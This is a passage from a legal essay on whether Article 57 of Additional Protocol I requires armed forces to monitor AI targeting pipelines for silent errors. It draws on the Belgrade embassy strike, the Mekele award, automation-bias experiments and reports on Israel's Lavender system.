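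The step from planning an attack to developing software is the weakest part of the argument. A programmer who trains a model three years before a war is not planning any attack and may not work for the armed forces. Afina avoids part of this difficulty by placing the obligation on the procuring state. But the argument still depends on reading "military operations" to include procurement, which the commentary's phrase about combat does not clearly cover. The argument also focuses on training data, but an agent trained on excellent data can still retrieve an old map on the day of the attack.

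### The case for a narrower duty

The strongest support for the narrow reading is the wording of Article 57. The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and concerns "the objectives to be attacked". Database clerks, software engineers and procurement officials do not normally plan attacks, and a data pipeline is not an objective to be attacked.

Sari's research supports the second point. Drafts going back to 1958 referred to the particular objectives to be attacked, and courts have looked at the evidence for individual targets. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether any credible intelligence supported the classification of the specific target. It did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside. On this view, an officer complies with the duty by checking the building thoroughly, whatever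 the quality of the database.

According to Wolf, Israel has taken a similar position in response to press reports about its software. It argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets just as they would without AI. The argument has some merit. If an anonymous caller says that a workshop makes drones, the law doesn't require the attacking force to investigate the caller's record of honesty. The force can send its own drone to look. If the footage proves the claim, it matters little that the caller was usually wrong, and one could say the same about a lead from an AI system.

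Both sides can cite the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* of June 2000. A committee wrote it to advise the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. Paragraph 29 says that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. This supports the broad reading because it describes a duty to organise the flow of information, not just to check one building.

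The rest of the paragraph gives the narrow reading more support. It describes the duty as "high but not absolute" and gives commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use. It also says that if precautions have worked in "a very high percentage of cases", a small number of failures does not necessarily make them generally inadequate. A force could argue that this covers an occasional silent failure.

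However, that defence requires the force to know the percentage. When failures are silent, a low number of known errors may only mean that nobody looked for them. A force that never tests its pipeline has little basis for saying that its precautions usually work, so a force that wants to rely on this defence for occasional errors has a reason to measure them.

The report has limited legal authority. Advisers to the prosecutor wrote it, not judges, although Wolf presents paragraph 29 as the tribunal's own summary of the law and Gbele cites it as international jurisprudence. The committee relied on documents alone, and NATO answered its questions about specific incidents only in general terms. The committee was also looking for crimes that require intention or recklessness, whereas a state can breach Article 57 without anyone committing a crime.

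### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The mistaken strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade happened on 7 May 1999, during the same campaign. According to the United States, the intended target, the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, stood about 300 metres away. No AI was involved, but the case shows how several checks can all fail to catch the same mistake. The CIA's director explained the error to Congress that July, and most of the public account depends on such statements from the US government.

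*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999) describes how an intelligence officer had the street address of the intended target, an agency's headquarters, but needed its coordinates. None of the three maps the officer consulted accurately showed the headquarters or the embassy's current location. The officer then estimated the position with a land navigation technique that gives only approximate results, and got the embassy's coordinates instead. The CIA reviewed the proposed target in three meetings without discussing how the officer had located it. The file contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at the military's European headquarters and in Washington assumed it was accurate.

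Two further checks should have revealed the error. First, staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other sensitive sites near the coordinates. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old address, about four miles away, so the searches found nothing. The estimate of civilian harm also listed no sensitive sites nearby. Second, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that an analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this comparison circular, because it could show that the numbers matched but not that they belonged to the right building.

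American officials had visited the embassy at its new site, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Another intelligence officer learned of the proposed target by chance. The officer did not suspect that the building was an embassy but thought the procurement agency was a block away, and telephoned a colleague at the task force in Naples three days before the strike. On the evening of the strike, the officer called again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way.

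A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the agreement between the databases proved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a protected site stands near the coordinates, and that each database would omit such a site 10% of the time but never list one that isn't there. If three independent databases all show no site, the chance that one is there falls to about 1 in 9,000. If all three were copied from the same source, the officer sees the same three clean results, but the second and third searches add no information and the chance is still about 1 in 91.

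Tenet told Congress that the databases catalogued targets, and that embassies and other places the United States did not plan to attack received relatively little attention. This is partly why the address was missing. Database maintenance was also among the first tasks that agencies cut when resources were tight. This is worrying when an agent searches for protected sites, because the search may depend on the records that armed forces maintain least.

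The ICTY committee recommended no investigation. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had given them wrong information. But it traced the failure to inadequate databases and the mistaken assumption that their contents were accurate. The US government responded by speeding up critical database updates and requiring its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. These are the kind of precautions the broad reading would require, because they were not part of any particular attack. However, Tenet presented them as ways to avoid another mistake, so they are weak evidence that the United States considered them a legal duty.

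### Software that supplies both the lead and the check

The Belgrade strike shows the main weakness in the argument that the source of a lead does not matter. The argument holds if the later check relies on separate evidence. If an agent suggests the workshop and an analyst then examines it with a new drone flight, the analyst can catch the agent's mistake. But if the analyst verifies the workshop by reading a file that the same agent compiled from the same databases, the check can repeat the mistake. The process would then have the same steps as one without AI, but fewer independent chances to find the mistake.

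Even on the narrow reading, a force sometimes has to examine its software. To show that the whole process verified the target, it must know which parts were independent, and that requires provenance records. If software carries out part of the verification, such as searching for a nearby clinic, and the search fails, that part of the verification has not happened. The officer who approves the file is checking a specific target in a specific attack, so the wording of Article 57 does not rule out asking whether the search ran.

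The two readings still lead to different results in some cases. Suppose a pipeline has a known fault, but officers recheck every target with fresh evidence before attacking. They have complied under the narrow reading, but under Wolf's approach the force might still have to repair the fault if doing so were feasible and would reduce the remaining risk. A duty to monitor the pipeline between attacks is also easier to derive from the broad reading, because there may be no target to verify between attacks.

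It can also be unclear who has the duty. Suppose an engineer configures the pipeline so that files advance even when a search fails. The engineer has affected many future attacks without planning any of them. The British manual, which Sari cites, extends the precautions to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier. An engineer at a software company would rarely meet that test. A commander who knows about the setting and approves targets anyway would clearly meet it, as would a planning officer who can choose between the agent's summary and the original records.

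## When is monitoring for errors a feasible precaution?

Even on the broad reading of the duty to verify a target, Article 57 requires a force to monitor its targeting pipeline only as far as is feasible. How much monitoring is feasible depends on the resources it takes and how many mistaken strikes it would prevent. It also depends on when feasibility is assessed, because a force cannot add logging to a pipeline on the night of an attack.

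### How the Protocol came to say "feasible"

The states that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s considered both stricter and looser wording. *Precautions in Attack under International Humanitarian Law* (Yashyna, 2018), a master's thesis that draws on the negotiating records, describes two versions of the duty in the draft. One required attackers to "ensure" that a target was military, which would have made the duty absolute. The other required them to "take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. Many delegates found "reasonable" too subjective, and most preferred "feasible", which the committee in charge took to mean practicable or practically possible. The equally authentic French text has "pratiquement possible".

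Canada, Germany, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted a reading of feasibility more generous to the attacker. In explaining their votes, they said that it should take account of circumstances "relevant to the success of military operations". The ICRC's commentary objects that this is too broad, because a state could neglect its humanitarian obligations by invoking success in general. On such a reading, a commander could dismiss almost any alert that slowed work through the target list. Yashyna found that none of these states had put the phrase in its military manual.

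Most lawyers now use a definition of feasible precautions from another treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, defines them as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances "ruling at the time", including humanitarian and military considerations. Canada, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom adopted this definition in declarations when they joined Protocol I. The protocol on mines also lists some relevant circumstances, including the availability of alternatives and possible measures to protect civilians, such as fencing, signs, warning and monitoring. The monitoring here is of minefields, so it is no precedent for software, but the list does suggest that a precaution should be judged against its alternatives.

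The declarations differ on what information a commander has to consider. Most of those Yashyna lists, including the British, German and Australian ones, refer to information "available" at the time, and Austria's refers to information "actually available". Canada, Ireland and New Zealand use the phrase "reasonably available", as does the United States, although it never joined the Protocol.

The difference could matter for the file on the drone workshop. Suppose the agent's summary omits the analyst's words "possibly residential upstairs", but the original note is in a database the officer could open. Under the Austrian wording, the officer might argue that only the summary was actually available, whereas under the Canadian wording the note counts too. Yashyna says the prevailing view among scholars is that commanders must make a reasonable effort to find relevant information and may be judged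 by what they could reasonably have found.

According to the ICRC's commentary, planners must ask for more information even if they have only slight doubt about a target. This requirement does little about silent failures, which by definition raise no doubt. An alert can raise that doubt and prompt planners to check the target again.

### Benefit against cost

On Wolf's reading of the definition, a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefits outweigh the military disadvantages of taking it. (The published sentence has "of not taking it", but the rest of the argument shows that this is a slip.) The benefit is the number of civilians who escape death or injury because the force took the precaution. The disadvantages include delay, extra staff, greater risk to the force's own troops and a lower chance of hitting the target.

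A study group of the International Law Association likewise agreed in *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (2017) that protecting one's own troops is a relevant military consideration when a force decides on precautions.

Wolf points out that this body of law rarely lets a state plead cost. A state cannot deliberately attack a civilian building and then argue that the prohibition was too expensive to obey. Cost can excuse a force from taking a particular precaution only if the attack would still meet the basic requirements of distinction and proportionality without that precaution.

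Lawyers disagree about whether the feasibility of a precaution depends on its financial cost. The US law of war manual includes as a factor the cost of a precaution "in terms of time, money, or other resources". The law professor Michael Schmitt, whom Yashyna quotes, sees no basis in humanitarian law for considering expense. The study group thought it risky to consider financial costs, because states could easily use them to manipulate the obligation. Counting analysts' time is less controversial, because analysts cannot do other military work while clearing alerts.

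### A calculation for 1,000 target files

A calculation with invented figures shows how Wolf's test would apply to monitoring. In the earlier example of a ten-step pipeline, about 96 of every 1,000 target files contain a silent failure. If 5% of those failures wrongly mark a civilian site as military, about 4.8 sites are mislabeled per 1,000 files. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures would spare about 4.3 of those sites, if nobody else would have noticed the mistakes.

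Suppose the monitor raises 120 alerts, of which about 86 are real errors and 34 are false alarms. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to review each alert, the review takes 60 hours, or about 14 hours for each civilian site spared. Eight analysts could finish it in a working day. When the targets are buildings and the force chooses the date of the attack, such a review would be hard to call infeasible.

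The table changes one assumption at a time and then all of them together.

| Changed assumption | Civilian sites spared | Analyst hours | Hours per site spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 60 | 14 |
| Only 10 files contain a silent failure | 0.45 | 21 | 47 |
| The monitor also raises an alert on half of the sound files | 4.3 | 269 | 62 |
| Later checks would have caught 90% of the wrongly marked sites anyway | 0.43 | 60 | 139 |
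| Each alert takes six hours to resolve | 4.3 | 720 | 167 |
| Only 0.1% of silent failures mark a civilian site as military | 0.09 | 60 | 694 |
| All five changes together | 0.0009 | 3,024 | 3.4 million |

No single change makes monitoring clearly unreasonable. The worst one results in 694 hours of work per site, or about 17 weeks for one analyst. Some commanders might hesitate to commit that much time, but many people would accept it to avoid bombing a clinic. Because the effects of the changes multiply, all five together result in around 1,700 years of one analyst's work per site, and it is hard to imagine a court requiring that. A force that calls monitoring infeasible would therefore usually have to show that several unfavourable conditions hold at once.

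The force would also need evidence for its figures. If it enters zero for silent failures because it knows of none, monitoring will appear to have no benefit. Fault injection would measure how often the monitor misses errors, but the force would still need to recheck a sample of real files to estimate how often they contain errors.

Time pressure can change whether monitoring is feasible, even if the number of hours stays the same. Suppose the 1,000 targets are vehicles, each will drive away within ten minutes, and every alert blocks a file for half an hour. The force then loses all 120 targets with an alert. About 4.3 are civilian vehicles and the other 116 or so are lawful targets, so the force gives up about 27 lawful targets for each civilian vehicle it spares. If the vehicles are rocket launchers about to fire on a town, that is a very serious loss. If they are fuel trucks that the force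 can find again tomorrow, it may not be.

However, some of those lost targets should not count as a disadvantage of monitoring. The study group concluded that an attacker must not proceed if it lacks the resources or capacity to establish that the target is military. If an alert raises a real doubt about a vehicle's status and nobody can resolve it in time, the force has to let the vehicle go anyway.

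The example of the vehicles also shows why it makes more sense to assess the feasibility of each monitoring measure than of monitoring as a whole. A force with a good reason to omit a new drone flight still needs a separate reason to omit an automatic comparison of dates.

### Can analyst hours and civilian lives go on one scale?

One objection to Wolf's test is that nobody knows how many analyst hours a civilian life is worth. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) collects versions of this objection from the debate about proportionality. One scholar compares military advantage and civilian casualties to apples and oranges, and others find no common denominator between them. According to the US manual, the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values".

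The International Law Association's study group thinks unlike things can still be weighed soundly, noting that human rights law also requires courts to do this, for example with public order and individual freedom. Wolf adds in a footnote that feasibility need not use the same standard as proportionality, but that somebody still has to decide which of the two quantities prevails.

These replies show that the comparison is possible, but they don't give an exchange rate. The force doesn't need one in easy cases, because almost any plausible rate favours monitoring at 14 hours per site and almost none does at 3.4 million hours. Reasonable people could disagree about the cases in between.

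Sometimes the force can also measure both sides in the same unit. Suppose it can spend 60 analyst hours verifying either the monitor's 120 alerts or 120 files picked at random. The random files would contain about 0.6 wrongly marked civilian sites, since 4.8 in 1,000 are wrong. The files with alerts would contain about 4.3. Even if the analysts found every mistake in the random files, following the alerts would spare about seven times as many sites. If the monitor raised alerts on half of the correct files, following them would spare only about 1.7 times as many. This comparison avoids the exchange rate, but it only helps with hours that the force has already set aside for verification.

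Vestner is more concerned with how AI changes the law itself. Software needs precise parameters, so armed forces that delegate parts of targeting to it have to convert open-ended legal terms into numbers. Vestner expects statistical certainty, at levels fixed in advance, to replace the judgement of a "reasonable commander", and thinks this practice will probably spread to decisions made without AI. In Vestner's example for feasibility, a force might reject a precaution that prevents harm less than 20% of the time and conflicts starkly with military constraints.

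A threshold like that leaves out how many people are at risk. A check that catches 15% of the errors in files on crowded apartment blocks may save more lives than one that catches 90% of the errors in files on empty warehouses. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) make a similar objection in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, arguing that treating certainty as a single threshold does not reflect how targeting works in practice.

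The calculation for 1,000 files has the same weakness if someone treats it as a rule. It counts sites, not people, and it gives decimals for quantities that nobody has measured. It is useful for showing which assumptions matter most, but it would be dangerous to program a limit of 14 hours per site into a pipeline and treat that limit as the legal standard. The study group accepts that a quasi-mathematical assessment of proportionality is sometimes possible, but its standard is still the judgement of a reasonable military commander.

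### Can a state plead that its system has no log?

A force has to install logs and separate codes for failed searches long before it needs them. But the accepted definition of "feasible" refers to circumstances "ruling at the time", so it is unclear whether a state can plead that a check was impossible because the system it had bought could not perform it.

The wording of the definition gives the state a reasonable case. An officer who has just received a target file cannot redesign the software. The British manual's list of factors for choosing a means of attack includes which weapons are available, but not which ones the state should have bought. Schmitt writes that once a force has bought equipment and supplied it to its troops, they must use it if it is available and using it makes military sense and will reduce civilian harm. This does not imply a duty to buy the equipment.

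But if states could always make this plea, they would have an incentive to know less about their own mistakes. Schmitt and other scholars hold that technologically advanced forces have to meet a higher standard, because more precautions are feasible for them. A state that bought software with good logs would therefore take on legal duties that it could have avoided by buying the same software without logs.

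The ICRC's commentary rejects that result, holding that the parties to a conflict have a duty "to have the means available to respect the rules of the Protocol". Yashyna uses this passage to argue that less advanced forces may do less than advanced ones but may not disregard the rules. Another leading commentary on the Protocol, by Bothe, Partsch and Solf, describes a continuing obligation to give high priority to collecting, evaluating and distributing target intelligence. Because this obligation continues between attacks, it is easier to apply to software than one that begins when an officer opens a file.

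The duty of constant care is the best textual basis for this answer. Yashyna takes it to apply throughout an armed conflict, and unlike the duty to verify, it does not fall only on those who plan or decide on attacks. One can therefore examine a force's decision to run a pipeline without logs when the force makes it, while other options are still open.

The argument from constant care, like Afina's argument about software development, is weakest for a contract that a defence ministry signs in peacetime. The duty is also too general to determine which events engineers should record, and a ministry could consider the matter carefully and still choose a system that turns out to record too little.

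However, a force keeps making decisions about its software during a war, long after buying it. Suppose that ten engineers would need three months to add a log. If the force learns on the first day of the war that the log is missing, it cannot have one that night. By the fourth month it has had enough time to add one, so its claim that checking is impossible is much weaker. If the supplier included a log and somebody switched it off, that claim is weak from the start, even on Schmitt's view, because the force already has the equipment.

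The two answers are easier to reconcile if the officer's obligations are considered separately from the state's. The officer on duty cannot change the fact that the log is missing, but it is missing because of choices that the state's own officials made and could have changed. The officer may therefore have done everything feasible that night even though the state failed to take constant care over the preceding months.

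A missing log may explain why the force omitted one check, but it does not make an unverified building a lawful target. If officers know that their pipeline cannot distinguish a failed search from one that found nothing, they have a reason to look for schools and clinics in another way. They can run a control query in a minute, and for a fixed target they may be able to get a recent image the same day.

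### The bombing of Mekele in 1998

Few tribunals have decided what counts as a feasible precaution when the cause of an error is unknown. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their war of 1998 to 2000, did so in its *Partial Award* of April 2004 on Ethiopia's central front claims. The award deals with an air raid on the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The case involved computerised aiming systems but no AI.

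On 5 June 1998 Eritrea sent four aircraft to Mekele, one at a time. The first strafed the airport, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At about five in the afternoon the third dropped its cluster bombs on the Ayder School and the surrounding neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport. About an hour later the fourth hit the same neighbourhood. According to Ethiopia, the bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

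Ethiopia argued that two aircraft could hardly have made the same mistake, so Eritrea must have aimed at the school. Eritrea admitted only the first of the two strikes on Ayder and called it an accident. It said that technicians had programmed the aiming computers of the third and fourth aircraft for two different military targets, and that both pilots had reported hitting their targets.

The Commission found that both aircraft had bombed the neighbourhood, but it was not convinced that Eritrea had done so deliberately. Eritrea had strong reasons to use its few aircraft against the airport, where Ethiopia's stronger air force was based. The Commission acknowledged that two identical errors were very unlikely and considered several explanations. In the confusion of the day, someone could have loaded both computers with "the same inaccurate targeting data". Alternatively, the third pilot might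 have released the bombs too early, and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke. The Commission never determined which of these happened, so the case is not an established example of a data failure.

The Commission nevertheless held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. It accepted Eritrea's choice of weapons and of the airport as a target. It also accepted that Eritrea had to use some inexperienced pilots and ground crew because it had very few experienced ones, and noted that the law does not require precautions that are "practically impossible". But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which the Commission thought showed "a lack of essential care".

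Eritrea's conduct after the raid made its position worse. The deputy commander of its air force knew of the early news reports but questioned only the third pilot, who claimed to have hit the target, and did not question the fourth pilot or have anyone inspect either aircraft's computer. The Commission received no evidence that Eritrea had changed its training or doctrine to prevent another such mistake. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots. Because Eritrea held or could have obtained all the critical information and did not provide it, the Commission drew adverse inferences, counting the missing evidence against Eritrea.

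The award partly supports both sides of the argument about procurement. A state can plead a genuine lack of capacity, as Eritrea did with its inexperienced crews, and a tribunal may accept it. But inexperience did not excuse Eritrea from taking care with the people and equipment it had, or from finding out what had gone wrong. Questioning a second pilot and inspecting two computers would have taken little effort. The equivalent for a targeting pipeline would be to examine the software and its data after a mistaken strike, before using them for the next thousand files.

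One can extend the award only so far. It concerns how Eritrea carried out the raid, whereas a false target file affects the choice of target. The failure rate was also extreme. Two failures in three bombing runs are much stronger evidence of a lack of care than 4.8 wrongly marked sites in 1,000 files, so the award does not show that the lower rate is enough to prove it.

The Commission's ruling has some value for states outside the Protocol, but it is limited. Eritrea had not joined the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions in 1998, so the Commission applied customary law and treated Article 57 as the best statement of it. Neither side had disputed that any provision of the Protocol was customary, and the Commission said it would have decided the point if they had. Israel or the United States might well dispute it. At the Sanremo roundtable published by IIHL, a speaker from the Israeli military,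 talking in a personal capacity, said that states disagree about the exact scope and wording of the customary rule.

The adverse inference may be the most relevant part of the award for forces that use AI agents. Eritrea could have questioned its pilots and chose not to share what they knew. A force whose pipeline kept no log might have nothing to share, and a tribunal could treat it more leniently for that reason. But if the force knew the log was missing and could have kept one, a tribunal could reason that the missing evidence was information the force "could have obtained".

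## Can a human reviewer catch an error that the software does not show?

When the software does not show an error, a human reviewer's ability to catch it depends on what the reviewer examines besides the target file. People often respond to demands for monitoring by saying that the law is satisfied as long as a person approves every target, but they assume that the person can tell when a file is wrong. US commanders say that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the same principle in the Israeli military, though it also lists over-trust in AI among the challenges.

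### Reading, checking and looking again

Suppose an officer receives the file on the drone workshop with the line "No protected sites within 300 metres". The officer can read the finished file and judge whether it makes sense. With more time, the officer can open the records behind it, such as the search log and the analyst's original note. The officer can also check again using a source or criterion that was not used to produce the file, such as a new drone flight.

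Reading the targeting data takes seconds, but it catches only errors that look odd. An experienced officer may notice that the coordinates lie in a lake or that the "factory" is the size of a garage, even if no engineer wrote a rule to check for that.

| Silent failure | Reading the file | Opening the records | Looking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search for protected sites failed | No, "none found" looks normal | Yes, if the log shows the failure | Yes, if the new source covers the area |
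| The agent left out "possibly residential upstairs" | No | Yes, the note has the words | Perhaps, if residents are visible |
| The agent invented the registered use | No, the entry fits the file | Yes | Perhaps, if the real use is visible |
| Two "sources" repeat one intercepted call | No, their agreement is reassuring | Yes, if each claim keeps the call's identifier | Yes, if the new source is independent of the call |
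| Misread coordinates point to the next building | Rarely | Yes, if the original format is there | Yes, if the officer knows what the workshop looks like |
| Every database has the same outdated entry | No | Only the entry's age may give it away | Yes |

A reviewer can check the underlying records only if the pipeline kept them, so human review is a poor reason to omit logs and provenance. Observing the target again can catch the most errors, but the officer still has to know what to look for. A drone flight that confirms trucks outside a workshop may miss a clinic inside. At Minab, several reviews of the building did not correct its label.

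### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject such output even when it is reliable. Legal writers worry mostly about automation bias, but the results of recent experiments with military personnel are more mixed.

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

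In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3% of trials (about one in twelve) and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

They suggest that military education explains the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In untimed practice rounds they got 77% right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can hardly do a task have little reason to resist advice. Still, the difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

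Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, according to the study. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice even when they kept a correct first answer that the AI agreed with. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

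The experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be in a target file. In the easier rounds, cadets could see all three identifying features and check the advice against the picture. The analysis left out the harder rounds, which hid one feature, because nobody could verify the advice in them. An officer who sees only an agent's summary is in a position closer to that of the cadets in the harder rounds.

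The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. Many silent failures lead to this kind of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that in aviation and monitoring tasks, automation bias has led people to overlook problems that older, non-AI systems failed to flag.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a military targeting system. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause much collateral damage. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more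 readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. He found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This finding is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to machines, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a hidden error, because a reviewer can distrust the software without knowing which files are wrong. Suppose five of 1,000 files wrongly mark a civilian site as military. An officer who rejects one file in five out of general suspicion, without knowing which are wrong, would remove about one of the five wrong files and 199 sound ones.

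Other studies also differ on how much people trust AI advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported two earlier experiments in which people trusted unreliable advice too much. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre suggested that people may sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at US war colleges in 2023 and found that their trust depended on the AI's purpose, its precision, and how much human control and outside oversight it had. The survey measured the officers' attitudes rather than their mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, which would make these differences less surprising.

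### What changes a reviewer's behaviour

In Shereshevsky's experiment, more detailed information eliminated the gap between trust in the software and trust in human officers. The abstract adds that explanations led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This is encouraging if the details are true, but an agent's explanation based on an outdated registry entry may make a false file more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best remedies for automation bias prompted people to verify the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. In a target file, the date of the imagery and the result code of each search would be more useful than a fluent paragraph of reasons, because an officer can check them.

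Information about testing also influences people's judgments. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. A force could therefore influence its reviewers by showing them how often the pipeline misses inserted faults. A reassuring label might influence them just as much, even if no such test supports it.

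Making the software more accurate can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variably accurate ones. A reviewer who has opened the records behind 200 files without errors may conclude that opening them is a waste of time. One possible remedy is to include files with known errors in training exercises and count how many each reviewer misses, as testers do with faults inserted in software.

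The order of steps in a review may also matter. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then judged how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, before and after receiving advice. After the advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their judgement, about 48% in both groups. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again. The dilemma had no factual answer. No group went without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again.

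Still, a reviewer whose judgement shifts this easily is a poor independent check if they see the recommendation first. A targeting pipeline could ask the analyst to classify the building from the imagery before it displays the agent's conclusion, then raise an alert if the two differ. This would not help if the imagery was outdated.

### The reported checks on Lavender's lists

The best-known account of superficial review is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972. It reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Early in the war, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or why the machine had chosen a name. One unnamed source said that people often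 served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, spoke of "just a few seconds".

The check on sex tested the list against a separate criterion. Wolf explains that officers reportedly assumed the system had made a mistake if a target was female, since they knew of no female operatives. But the check could catch only mistakes about women. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 listed people are women and that the system mistakenly lists equal numbers of men and women. Officers would remove the 50 women, and about 50 civilian men would remain among the 950 names, or just over 5%. If the system mistakenly listed more men than women, even more civilian men would remain. Finding women on the list would therefore suggest that it also included civilian men, and a force could have used the number of women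 to estimate its error rate.

At 20 seconds per name, the reported check takes about 56 hours for 10,000 names, whereas a review of the underlying intelligence at 30 minutes per name would take 5,000 hours. The time saved is presumably part of the check's appeal.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. The IDF told the Guardian that it used no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether a person was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports that the IDF added that the database was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In another statement, the IDF called it "completely false" that its tools autonomously select targets or that it uses them for unlawful strikes.

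Part of the denial conflicts with later reporting. An NZ Herald article describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, which is hard to distinguish from a prediction. Other later evidence may favour the IDF. Kahn and colleagues cite a Washington Post investigation in concluding that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Wolf notes that the facts are disputed and uses the report only as an illustration.

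The directives and the sources' accounts could both be accurate, since some analysts may not have followed the directives. The report is evidence that some people involved remembered very brief checks. It does not cover AI agents, and it cannot establish how common such checks were, how many civilians died because of them, or whether any silent failure occurred.

Even if reviews did take only 20 seconds, that would not prove automation bias. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue. If officers had orders to adopt the lists without checking the intelligence, the reviews were brief mainly because of policy, and training individual officers to be more sceptical would have done little to change that.

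The IDF's account also does not make clear whether the analysts used evidence from outside the database in their examinations. An analyst who checks only the intercepted calls that the database has already combined can catch a bad summary but not a false source.

### Does Article 57 require human judgement?

Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to make the judgements in Article 57. The ICRC holds that people must, and in a 2019 paper it said that the design and use of AI systems, expressly including decision support systems, must enable combatants to make those judgements.

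In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl points to the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as one of the few places where humanitarian law implies a human decision-maker. But Greipl thinks lawyers imagine an idealised person who is rational, unbiased and in control of the technology. Real officers are likely to miss an AI system's mistake when it matches their assumptions. Greipl's example is a civilian with a disability whose unusual way of walking leads a system to flag them as a threat. Giving officers more time would help but probably not enough, so Greipl wants safeguards throughout a system's life, from the decision to invest in it to evaluation after use.

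In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying that a human must perform it, and suggests that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. Jensen finds no consensus among states that the law requires human judgement in selecting targets. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of complying with the law but should not be an end in itself.

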